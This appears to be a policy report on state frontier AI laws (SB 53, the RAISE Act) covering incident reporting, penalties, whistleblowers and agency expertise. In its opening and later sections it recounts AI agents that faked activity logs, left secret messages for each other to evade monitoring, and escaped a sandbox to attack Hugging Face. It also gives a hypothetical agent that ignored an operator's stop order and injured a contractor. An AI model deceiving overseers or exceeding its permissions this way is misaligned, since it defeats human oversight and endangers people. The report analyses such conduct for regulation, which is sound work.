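The fourth entry is harder to dismiss, at least for OpenAI. According to Mission Local's summary of METR's report, agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" may not help OpenAI, because the test was designed to measure skill at exploiting software, not to see whether agents would falsify logs. The bigger obstacle is the last condition, that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning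 shot" and evidence that loss-of-control incidents are now possible. A lawyer could reasonably argue that this meets the condition, but another could answer that agents stealing the answers to a test falls far short of agents killing 50 people.

Anthropic's cases fit the entry less well. Its models attacked real systems because the company had told them everything was simulated, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape the test environment.

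Cal OES publicly ruled out a reporting duty before the facts that bear on the fourth entry had been published. At a joint Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, the agency's deputy director for homeland security, agreed that OpenAI's incident did not meet the threshold (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). An OpenAI representative had told the same hearing that he could not yet give a legal classification because the company was still investigating. The company's technical report and METR's findings came out 16 days later. Cal OES may have had private information at the time of the hearing, since Snow said the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents.

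The agency later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain how officials read the fourth entry. A short published explanation would help, because developers now have to guess which incidents the entry covers.

Wiener blamed the loss of his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He told Mission Local that it would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill", and that events had vindicated people whose warnings critics had dismissed as science fiction. His claim about coverage is plausible, because SB 1047 did not require an injury and its triggers included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could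 have made much the same argument. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

### What Cal OES has received

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow at the August hearing whether any reports had come into the portal. Snow gave no number. He told legislators that what the state knew about the summer's incidents came from voluntary public disclosure, not from any reporting duty. No count of reports of any kind appears to be public.

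Snow also said that Cal-CSIC had briefed frontier developers on their duties after the incidents and was establishing standard operating procedures for reports about extreme AI events. By then, SB 53 had been in force for more than seven months. The agency's late start is understandable, because its dedicated funding began only in July. Still, if a developer had reported an emergency in the spring, staff would probably have had to improvise.

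Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful to the state than anything SB 53 would produce. She has a point about the level of detail, since OpenAI's account runs to thousands of words and a statutory report can be a few sentences. OpenAI and Anthropic also published faster than California's deadline would have required. OpenAI published one day after making the connection, and Anthropic published six days after. But voluntary disclosure depends on the company's willingness, and the German case reached the public through journalists about four months after it happened.

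### The portal

Developers and members of the public can reach Cal-CSIC's portal through a link or a QR code on the Cal OES website. The page does not list the four kinds of incident and refers readers to the full bill, so a member of the public would have to find the definition in the statute.

The section of SB 53 that governs the form, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, sets only the minimum contents of a report and does not prevent Cal OES from adding questions. The most useful additions would be the name of the model, a contact who can be reached by phone at night, and whether the model still has the access it misused. The law also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents that involve models below the computation threshold.

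Reports from the public could matter more than the statute implies. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. As a member of the public, Hugging Face could have reported the intrusion through the portal, but it would have struggled to explain why the intrusion qualified, since it did not know whose model was involved. Cal OES "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so an overworked office could lawfully ignore the victim's report and wait for the developer's.

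### After a report arrives

Neither state's law lays out a procedure for the agency. The steps below are the ones any incident desk would need.

| Step | What the law requires | What the law allows | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Nothing | Automatic receipt | Clerical |
| Judge urgency | Review of developers' reports, with no deadline | In California, review of public reports | Knowledge of AI agents and of cyber or biological threats |
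| Ask for more | Nothing | Informal questions; in New York, a rule requiring follow-up | Reading logs and spotting gaps in an account |
| Alert others | Weighing of the risks before passing on a report | Sharing with other parts of government | Knowing who can act, and what to leave out |
| Record | Nothing specific | A standard classification | Consistent coding |
| Publish | Anonymised yearly report | In New York, recommendations for changing the law | Statistics and careful editing |

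Judging urgency is the step most likely to go wrong. Cal-CSIC's analysts can tell whether a company has contained an ordinary intrusion, for example by checking that it has changed the passwords and isolated the machines. Incidents involving AI agents may require different questions. On 8 July OpenAI could truthfully have told an official that it had rebuilt the affected server and revoked the agents' credentials, but agents were back on the internet the same day. An official with experience of AI agents might have asked whether the company had changed the model as well as the server.

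Someone also has to be available to make the judgement when a report arrives on a Saturday night. Cal OES has an advantage over DIGIT because its warning centre is already staffed around the clock. Those staff could at least apply a short checklist and call a specialist.

Officials who want more information depend on the company's cooperation, unless DIGIT writes the follow-up rule that the RAISE Act permits. A modest version might require a second report after 30 days and a final one when the company finishes its investigation. Under that schedule, OpenAI would have filed an update around 20 August and the full report soon afterwards, which is close to what it did anyway, so the rule would make more difference with a company less willing to publish.

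SB 53 lets Cal OES or the Attorney General pass a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law does not list victims as recipients. If a model had left harmful software on a public site, for example, the companies that had downloaded it would most need to know. Cal-CSIC routinely issues cyber warnings and could presumably base one on the report without sharing the report itself. Its operating procedures should settle this in advance, because staff who first encounter the confidentiality clause during an emergency may decide to say nothing.

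Snow told legislators that Cal-CSIC coordinates directly with the FBI, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of Homeland Security, so Cal OES is well placed to alert others to a cyber incident. It is less clear whom its staff would call about a model that had deceived its developer but had not yet attacked anyone.

### One incident under two laws

Suppose that in 2027 a developer uses its own frontier model to run the cooling system of a data centre in California. The model also operates in New York, so both states' laws apply.

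| Time | Event | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 1 March, 14:00 | A valve opens and steam burns a contractor. Staff suspect a mechanical fault. | No deadline yet | No deadline yet |
| Wed 3 March, 10:00 | Logs show that the AI agent reopened the valve after an operator had told it to stop. | The 15 days arguably start | The 72 hours start |
| Wed 3 March, 16:00 | Staff find that the agent still controls valves at a second site, where people are working. | The 24 hours start | The 24 hours start |
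| Thu 4 March, 16:00 | | Company must have alerted an appropriate authority | Same |
| Sat 6 March, 10:00 | | Nothing due at Cal OES | Report due at DIGIT |
| Mon 8 March | The company's review confirms that it lost control of the agent. | The 15 days start, on the company's preferred reading | Report already filed |
| Thu 18 March | | Report due, counting from 3 March | |
| Tue 23 March | | Report due, counting from 8 March | |

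New York's office is 2,500 miles from the accident but would have the report 12 to 17 days before California's office had to receive one. The emergency alert might go to a county fire department, which could clear the second site but would have no reason to tell Cal-CSIC that an AI model caused the accident. Cal OES could fix this by asking developers to copy it on any 24-hour alert. A company that wanted a good relationship with the state would probably agree.

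A company could satisfy either state's form with a brief report stating that on 1 March an agent in internal use reopened a coolant valve after being told to stop, that a contractor suffered burns, and that the company considers this a loss of control causing bodily injury. Officials would still not know why the agent ignored the instruction, whether the company's customers use the same model to control machinery, or whether the company fixed the problem by changing the model or by padlocking the valve.

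If the contractor had been on a lunch break when the valve opened, the company would have had nothing to report in either state, even though the agent would have behaved the same way and the danger to the next contractor would have been the same.

### The first annual report

Cal OES must give the Legislature and the governor anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed in its first annual report, due on 1 January 2027. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other laws prohibit Cal OES from disclosing.

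Cal OES has to cover only the incident reports it has reviewed, so its published report could be accurate without revealing a backlog of unread ones. The simplest remedy is for Cal OES to include the number of incident reports it received, the number it reviewed and the typical delay between receipt and review. These figures would reveal no sensitive information.

Keeping companies anonymous will be difficult because there are so few of them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, although Anthropic also publishes a framework under the law. If the report describes one incident involving a model's deception, readers will guess the company, probably correctly. Officials worried about this may cut the description to almost nothing.

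If Cal OES has reviewed no incidents, its first report could be a single line. Given the events of summer 2026, the most likely explanation for a zero would be that the law's definition of an incident excludes nearly everything that happens, though legislators might read it as reassuring or as proof that companies are ignoring the law. Cal OES is free to add a section on the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents, which are already public, and show which part of the definition each one did not meet. That section would probably be the most useful part of the report.

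### Too few reports or too many

A narrow definition of an incident leaves staff idle in the job that the Legislature most clearly gave them. They build no experience, and the first report they handle may concern a disaster. A broad definition could bring in more reports than they can handle, because AI companies run enormous numbers of tests and models misbehave in many of them, usually in trivial ways. Under a rule requiring developers to report every unauthorised action by an agent, the Hugging Face episode alone might have generated hundreds of reports if each of the 700 agents counted as a separate incident.

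Under the middle estimate, Cal OES's two funded positions have about 1,500 spare hours a year, enough for about 38 more reports at 40 hours each. If staff sort reports first, spending one hour on each and the full 40 hours only on the most serious 5%, the average falls to about three hours and the spare time covers about 500 more reports.

In their Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the triage of incident information as another of California's important early choices. They expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential, and they advise California to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Triage supports that goal because an office that can sort reports quickly can handle more of them.

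Officials could triage most reports using four facts: whether the model still has the access it misused, whether it reached anyone outside the company, whether it injured anyone, and whether other organisations use the same model or tool. An official can establish these in one phone call. Finding out why the model behaved as it did is harder and can wait a week.

The risk of overwhelming the office also depends on how broad the new definition is. If it covered any case in which a model entered someone else's system without permission, the public record for 2026 would include two incidents at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and at least one at Meta. Six reports at 40 hours each would take 240 hours, a small part of the office's spare time. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because Anthropic found its three only by searching through at least three months of old records, but it would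 have to be several times higher to overwhelm two people.

That search points to a weakness that no definition of an incident would fix. Both states' deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a company that never reviews its test records may never discover an incident it would have to report. Anthropic's review found intrusions that neither it nor the victims it first contacted had noticed, and under a stricter law it would have had to file three reports with a regulator as a result. An agency that wants companies to keep looking should treat incidents they find themselves more leniently than those found by a victim or a journalist.

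### Sharing among states

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes New York's act as harmonised with California's, so officials in one state can readily understand reports filed in the other. From January 2027, a company will often report the same incident to all three states, and a small office in each will try to understand it separately.

In a Lawfare article on 24 September 2026, Narayan proposed using the financial regulators' platform, which could connect the state agencies. He uses the Hugging Face attack as an example of the risks from unreleased models. Without the platform, a state that has no frontier AI law of its own has no official way to learn about such risks.

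The proposal would help most with timing. In the invented case above, New York could have warned California on 6 March. The proposal would also let the states divide investigations, with one office handling a biological incident for all three and another handling a cyber incident.

Such sharing faces some obstacles. Unlike DFS, Cal OES and the Illinois emergency agency are not financial regulators, and they would need access to a system built for banking and insurance officials. New York's act clearly allows the sharing, but California's list of permitted recipients ends with "appropriate state agencies", which most naturally means California agencies. Cal OES's lawyers would have to decide whether the phrase also covers New York agencies.

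An incident report might also lose its confidentiality when one state sends it to another. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law if they are submitted to Cal OES under the act. A copy that New York forwards doesn't clearly qualify, although other exemptions might protect it. The states could settle this in a written agreement before exchanging reports. Until they do, a cautious official would summarize a report by phone instead of sending it.

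Emergency agencies' existing channels might suit California and Illinois better than a banking platform. Cal-CSIC already works with the national network of fusion centres, where state and federal officials exchange threat information, and with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves state and local governments. Illinois's agency is also its homeland security office, so its staff would be more familiar with these channels. Either the banking platform or the emergency channels would work, provided that all three offices use the same system.

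### Federal reports in place of state reports

SB 53 also allows Cal OES to designate, by regulation, a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to state incident reporting. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that declares its intention to follow the federal standard complies with California's reporting section by doing so, and violates state law if it breaks that standard. Federal guidance that was otherwise voluntary would therefore become enforceable under state law against developers that had made this declaration.

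The federal standard does not have to require reports to California, so a company could lawfully send its incident reports only to the federal government. Cal OES would then have less to describe in its annual report. New York avoided this problem by requiring developers that use the federal route to send copies to DIGIT.

Cal OES has no obvious federal rule to designate yet. The United States has no comprehensive AI law, although CSIS reports that the core elements of the state acts are inspiring a possible federal bill. If one passes, lawyers at Cal OES will have to compare its incident definition with the four entries in SB 53's. They will also have to keep checking the federal standard, because the agency must revoke the regulation if the standard stops meeting the conditions. Designation is optional, so Cal OES could wait to designate a federal standard until the federal agency that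 receives the reports agrees to pass them on.

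## Investigating and penalising violations

A company that hides an incident, misleads the public about its safety work or ignores its own framework can face a lawsuit. In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, but victims, rival companies and advocacy groups can complain to the Attorney General's office.

A large developer violates California's SB 53 if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million. New York's Attorney General can sue over the same four violations.

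Under the final RAISE Act, a New York court can impose a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation, although Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in December 2025 that fines would start at that amount. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The earlier version of the act had allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine also described the fines alongside the powers of DFS, so a reader could think that DFS imposes them. According to the New York State Senate's text of the act, the Attorney General must go to court for the large penalties, while the DFS office can itself impose small daily penalties for registration failures after a hearing.

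| Who acts | Violation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | The four violations above | $1 million per violation |
| New York Attorney General | The same four | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| DIGIT, within DFS | No current disclosure statement, false information in one, or unpaid charges | $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected statement, plus the charges owed |

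Illinois divides the work in a similar way. Its emergency agency fines companies that don't register, and its Attorney General sues over the rest.

DIGIT receives companies' incident reports but cannot fine a company for filing one late. It has to refer the matter to the Attorney General, who decides whether to sue.

The main penalties in California and New York also apply only to large developers. If a smaller frontier developer concealed an incident, neither Attorney General could seek a penalty under these acts. Davis Polk (2026) noticed this gap for misleading statements, but the wording leaves the same gap for the other duties. California's Attorney General might be able to use the state's general unfair competition law instead, which covers any unlawful business practice.

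### What the penalties amount to

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of yearly revenue, or about 17 hours of revenue, for the smallest company that can incur one, which has revenue of about $500 million a year. For a company with yearly revenue of $10 billion, it is about 53 minutes of revenue. The $30 million ceiling that New York's amendments removed would have been 6% of the smaller company's yearly revenue.

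Penalties add up faster for repeated violations. A company on the default schedule that sent no internal-use summaries for a year would miss four in each state. California could seek up to $4 million and New York up to $10 million, because New York's higher maximum for later violations would apply to the last three. The combined $14 million is 2.8% of revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, but 0.14% for a company with $10 billion.

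Neither act settles how to count a violation that continues, such as selling a model for 100 days without a test the company had promised. If a California court counted each day as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $100 million. A New York court seems unlikely to count that way, because legislators set a penalty "for each day" for registration failures but left those words out of the Attorney General's section.

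Neither act provides for a court order that would make a company run a missing test or withdraw the model. For most large developers, the main burdens of a case would be the publicity and having to hand over internal documents.

### From a lead to a lawsuit

An investigation can begin with publicly visible evidence, such as a new model released without a transparency report, or with a complaint or a tip from an employee. In California, Cal OES may pass on an incident report. Illinois will have another source from 2028, when companies must send its Attorney General redacted copies of their audit reports.

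Investigators must then secure the evidence. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years any text they redact from published documents, but it has no such rule for test logs or internal messages. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, 13 days after the company disclosed its role. They told it to preserve 11 categories of material, including notes that AI agents had left for later versions of themselves, records of earlier intrusions, and records of any staff concerns about safeguards during testing. They warned of court sanctions if evidence disappeared. None of the 15 states has a frontier AI safety law, so they relied on consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes.

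Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives the state's Attorney General a special power to demand records. Both offices have to rely on their general powers, which in California have been enough to start a case. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that his office had opened its formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident that same month.

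Once an agency has subpoenaed a company's records, it needs someone who can interpret them. Suppose a company promised to test whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and the records show that it spent two afternoons testing a weakened version of the model. A lawyer can establish those facts, but an expert witness has to explain whether anyone in the field would call that a test, and the company will hire its own expert to dispute that testimony.

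Most investigations never reach a trial. California's inquiry into OpenAI's plan to restructure itself as a business is the best guide to how long it takes to negotiate an outcome with a frontier developer. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the inquiry took a year and a half and included extensive negotiations. OpenAI made concessions on its charitable assets, on giving priority to safety and on staying in California. Under SB 53, a settlement could benefit the public more than a penalty. For example, a company could agree to replace the phrase "appropriate mitigations" in its framework with a list of those mitigations in return for a smaller payment.

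### Whistleblowers

Only employees are likely to report some violations, because outsiders can't see whether a company skipped an internal test or sent Cal OES a misleading summary.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", defined as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Nor may it punish them for doing so. The employees need only reasonable cause to believe the information.

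An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue. If they show that the report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

These protections are strong, but the main criticism is that they cover too few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. In May 2026, some OpenAI staff noticed odd agent activity on internal systems, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An engineer whose job was to keep a server running might not be protected, even if they found alarming notes on it, because they would probably not count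 as responsible for assessing critical safety incidents.

Under SB 53, such an engineer is protected only by the state's general whistleblower law, which covers employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. That protection is valuable if the company has broken its framework, but it helps much less if the danger is legal, as a good deal of alarming behaviour is under the narrow definition of an incident.

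The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, as Davis Polk points out, but New York workers may be better off than this suggests. The state's general Labor Law protects people, including former employees and independent contractors, who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. In September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James directly urged AI workers to come forward. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), by the news site FingerLakes1, describes a confidential portal that accepts anonymous reports from anyone with inside knowledge.

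### Proving that a company broke its own framework

To win a case over a broken commitment in California, the Attorney General would have to prove four things:

1. The company is a large frontier developer. Its computing use and often its revenue are private, so the state may have to demand the figures.
2. The commitment was in the document that serves as the company's framework under SB 53, in the version that applied on the day.
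3. The commitment covered this model in these circumstances.
4. The company didn't do what it had committed to do.

The state doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt or that the company meant to break its commitments. SB 53 excuses statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but not other conduct. A company that honestly misread its own framework and skipped a required safeguard has still broken the law, though a court would probably treat the violation as less severe.

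The third point would decide most cases, because companies write their frameworks in general terms and no court has ruled on how to read one. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the side that wrote it, but they tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly, in favour of the accused. SB 53 directs courts to interpret the act liberally to serve its purposes, but that instruction may not extend to a company's framework.

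### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public complaint under SB 53 concerned this problem. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account.

The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The company's Preparedness Framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

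OpenAI replied that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the safeguards. It reads the framework as requiring them only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and internal experts' judgement that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

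Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. It also argued that the company couldn't definitively prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

The complaint's argument about wording is stronger than its argument about autonomy. If the framework in force on release day required the safeguards for every "high" model, a statement in a safety report wouldn't have changed that, because SB 53 requires changes to a framework to go through a set procedure. The argument about autonomy would be harder to use in court because the state has to prove its case. Inconclusive results from OpenAI's tests wouldn't be enough. The Attorney General would need evidence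 that the model probably had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this.

Nolan wrote that penalties could reach millions of dollars. The maximum for one missing set of safeguards on one model would more likely be $1 million. A second charge, that OpenAI misled the public about its compliance, would face the good-faith defence, which the ambiguity would strengthen.

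The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. It doesn't appear to have taken any public step on the complaint since. The office may be investigating carefully, may have decided the case was too weak, or may not have had time to look at it. The department's dedicated funding was more than four months away.

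The same complaint would be harder to make today because the newer document that OpenAI names as its framework under California law specifies little about what must happen when a model reaches a given tier.

### Cases under older laws

Bonta filed his first public lawsuit over frontier AI safety in November, against OpenAI. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported the suit on 17 November, about seven weeks after the subpoena. He accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk.

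An Attorney General can accuse an AI developer of deceptive practices and of concealing serious risks without SB 53. Florida has no frontier AI safety law, but its Attorney General made both accusations in a lawsuit against OpenAI (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

Older laws have advantages for the state over SB 53. A court can order a company to stop a public nuisance, whereas SB 53 provides only for monetary penalties. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation, so 400 of them could bring the total to $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

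The Hugging Face attack shows why a prosecutor might prefer them. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, put the incident outside both the reporting and enforcement rules of SB 53. That may be too broad, since the Attorney General could still sue if OpenAI had broken a commitment in its framework during the tests. To do so, he would first have to identify a commitment firm enough for OpenAI to have broken it.

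Hacking law is another possibility. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute argued that if a foreign state had done what OpenAI's agents did, it would likely have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. James's office in New York says its civil powers extend to alleged violations of that act. The obstacle is that the act punishes intentional access to a computer, and OpenAI didn't tell its agents to attack Hugging Face.

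SB 53 would still be useful in a case under an older law. A lawyer alleging that a company deceived the public about safety needs a clear public statement to compare with the company's conduct, and the framework and transparency reports required by SB 53 provide one.

### How many cases the staff could carry

California's Department of Justice hasn't published a caseload estimate for its eight SB 53 positions, but it did give one in a funding request on illegal online gambling, which the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee considered at the same March hearing. The department asked for $1.1 million a year for two lawyers, a legal secretary, outside consultants and expert witnesses. It expected to litigate one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years.

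At the same ratio of staff to cases, eight positions could handle three to five cases at a time. The budget would probably support only two to four, since the SB 53 team has $2.1 million a year after its first year, a little under twice the gambling budget. If each case lasts three years, the office could start about one new case a year.

Even that may be optimistic. The team also has to review whistleblower reports and summarise them each year, and some of its positions may be for analysts and IT staff, as in the department's original estimate. AI companies can afford better lawyers than most gambling sites, and the evidence is harder to understand. But many inquiries end with a letter or a quick settlement, and the department can borrow lawyers. Its Public Rights Division has twelve sections, including one for consumer protection, and the governor's budget gave it four more positions to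 enforce a separate law, the California AI Transparency Act.

A three-year case would also cost between $1.7 million and $3.3 million, based on the gambling figures. A case over one skipped test would therefore lose money even if the state won the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. Prosecutors don't bring cases for profit, but a department with room for one new case a year will probably choose one with several violations or a large public harm. A company with one modest breach can reasonably expect the state not to bring a case.

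Extra money for consumer-protection cases would normally come from a fund that holds penalties from earlier cases. The state has borrowed $280 million from that fund over two years to support its general budget, and Senate staff projected a balance of only $1.9 million for 2026-27.

The size of New York's team is unknown. James announced the ASSET unit on 17 November, 45 days before the RAISE Act takes effect, and her office was still building it, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). The unit is part of the office's Economic Justice Division, where its leader, Cristy Phillips, was previously special counsel. It will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, which already investigates online businesses.

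ASSET's remit extends well beyond frontier AI to consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams, online safety and policy proposals, according to StateScoop. New Yorkers are likely to send far more complaints about fake celebrity investment videos than about missing internal-use summaries. The charges that fund DIGIT probably won't fund ASSET, since DFS collects them to cover the cost of administering the RAISE Act. If ASSET has ten people and nine of them spend 2027 on scams and chatbots, the state will be able to do less about frontier models than the announcement suggested.

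### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how an AI disclosure law can fail for lack of enforcement. Employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must commission an independent bias audit of the tool every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation.

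In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that work. The department had relied on complaints, and it received two in two years. When the auditors phoned the city's 311 information line to ask about the law, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one that wasn't complying. The auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32.

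Few people complained because rejected candidates rarely know that software made the decision or that the law entitles them to notice. Nearly every employer would have appeared to obey the law if judged by complaints alone.

Frontier AI laws share this weakness where the documents are confidential, because members of the public cannot complain that a company's internal-use summary was missing or misleading. The weakness is smaller for published documents, since groups such as the Midas Project read them closely and the state has perhaps half a dozen companies to check instead of thousands of employers.

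The gap between one violation and 17 is the more worrying finding, because city staff had looked at the same companies and missed the problems. California's State Auditor could do the same for SB 53 by checking every large developer's framework and transparency reports for apparent violations and comparing the results with the Department of Justice's own list. One person could review six companies' documents in a few months. Without such a check, a year with no cases could mean either that the companies were complying or that nobody was reading their documents.

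### Federal challenges

Any case under these acts could also test whether the act is valid. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, although StateScoop describes President Trump's December 2025 order as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. To block a state law, the federal government has to persuade a court, or Congress has to pass a statute.

The Great American AI Act, a congressional proposal that was still a discussion draft in November 2026, would override state laws regulating AI and authorise $100 million a year for a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That is about 35 times what California gives Cal OES and the Department of Justice together for SB 53, so the federal office might well have more technical capacity than any state office. A coalition of state lawmakers asked Congress in June to reject the draft. New York Attorney General Letitia James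 had earlier joined a bipartisan coalition against federal limits on state AI laws.

Any defendant sued under SB 53 could argue that federal law preempts it, because the act says it doesn't apply where that is the case. Another clause exempts a developer where the act strictly conflicts with the developer's contract with a federal agency. A company sued by the Attorney General could litigate either point for a year before anyone discussed its safety tests. This gives prosecutors one more reason to prefer consumer-protection law, which courts have upheld for decades.

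Companies could also argue that the acts force them to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law, finding that the state probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. California should have a stronger case for AI frameworks, because a description of how a company measures biological weapons risk is further from political opinion than a policy on hate speech. But the state's lawyers would have to win that argument, possibly in several courts.

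The SB 53 budget doesn't include staff to defend the law in court. The California Department of Justice's Civil Law Division handles most constitutional challenges to state laws. The department has also filed more than 50 lawsuits and 60 supporting briefs against actions of the current federal administration. It spent $20.4 million on this federal litigation in 2024-25 and projected a need for $34 million the year after. The governor proposed another $10 million a year until mid-2029, which would bring the 2026-27 allocations listed by Senate staff to about $26 million.

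The $34 million averages at most $680,000 per lawsuit, about a third of the SB 53 team's yearly budget. A challenge to SB 53 could easily cost more, because California fights most of its federal cases in coalitions that share the work but would have to defend its own statute largely by itself.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let their remaining provisions stand if a court strikes one down. A court could invalidate the duty to publish frameworks, for instance, but leave the duty to report incidents, which is easier to defend on free-speech grounds because the reports go to an agency and not to the public.

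## Obtaining technical expertise

California has lawyers who could defend SB 53 in court, though the SB 53 budget doesn't pay for their time. It has far fewer people who could tell a judge or a Cal OES manager whether a company tested its model properly. An agency can hire such people, rely on private experts, or get help from the federal government, universities and foreign institutes.

### The skills the work calls for

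Agencies are most likely to lack people who can evaluate models and judge safety arguments. An evaluator knows how to test a model and how much effort it takes to draw out abilities it doesn't show at first. Judging a safety argument means finding any step between a company's evidence and its conclusion that doesn't hold, as METR did when it criticised Anthropic's staff survey.

| Skill | A question it answers | Cal OES | DIGIT |
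|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models | Did the company try hard enough to find a dangerous ability? | Perhaps a CCST science adviser | No specialist announced |
| Judging safety arguments | Does the evidence support "low risk"? | Michael Chen, a co-author of the Carnegie report | No specialist announced |
| Cybersecurity | Has the company contained the intrusion? | Cal-CSIC's analysts | DFS staff who regulate banks' cybersecurity |
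| Biology | Would this answer help an amateur make a pathogen? | Emergency planners, who deal with the consequences | No specialist announced |
| Law | May we share this report? | The agency's lawyers | Deputy director Marc Gilman and DFS's lawyers |

Cal OES is strongest in cybersecurity. Besides Cal-CSIC, it oversees the State Threat Assessment System, a network of centres that share intelligence (Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026). The Illinois agency has an unusual strength in radiation specialists, having absorbed the state's Department of Nuclear Safety two decades ago.

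The widest gap in expertise is probably in biology. California's public health department employs microbiologists, but incident reports are the only material SB 53 clearly lets Cal OES send them. A company is more likely to describe the early signs of a dangerous ability in an internal-use summary than in an incident report.

### Hiring

Cal OES's hiring of Chen is the best evidence that a state can recruit someone who already knows the subject. He previously worked on the Carnegie report at the University of Oxford. It is unclear whether he fills one of the two SB 53 posts. If he does, half of that team understands frontier AI policy, which is a better start than the budget alone would suggest.

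New York's first hire was a compliance specialist. Spangler mentions no director in his account of Gilman's appointment as deputy, so Gilman was then the most senior person publicly attached to the office.

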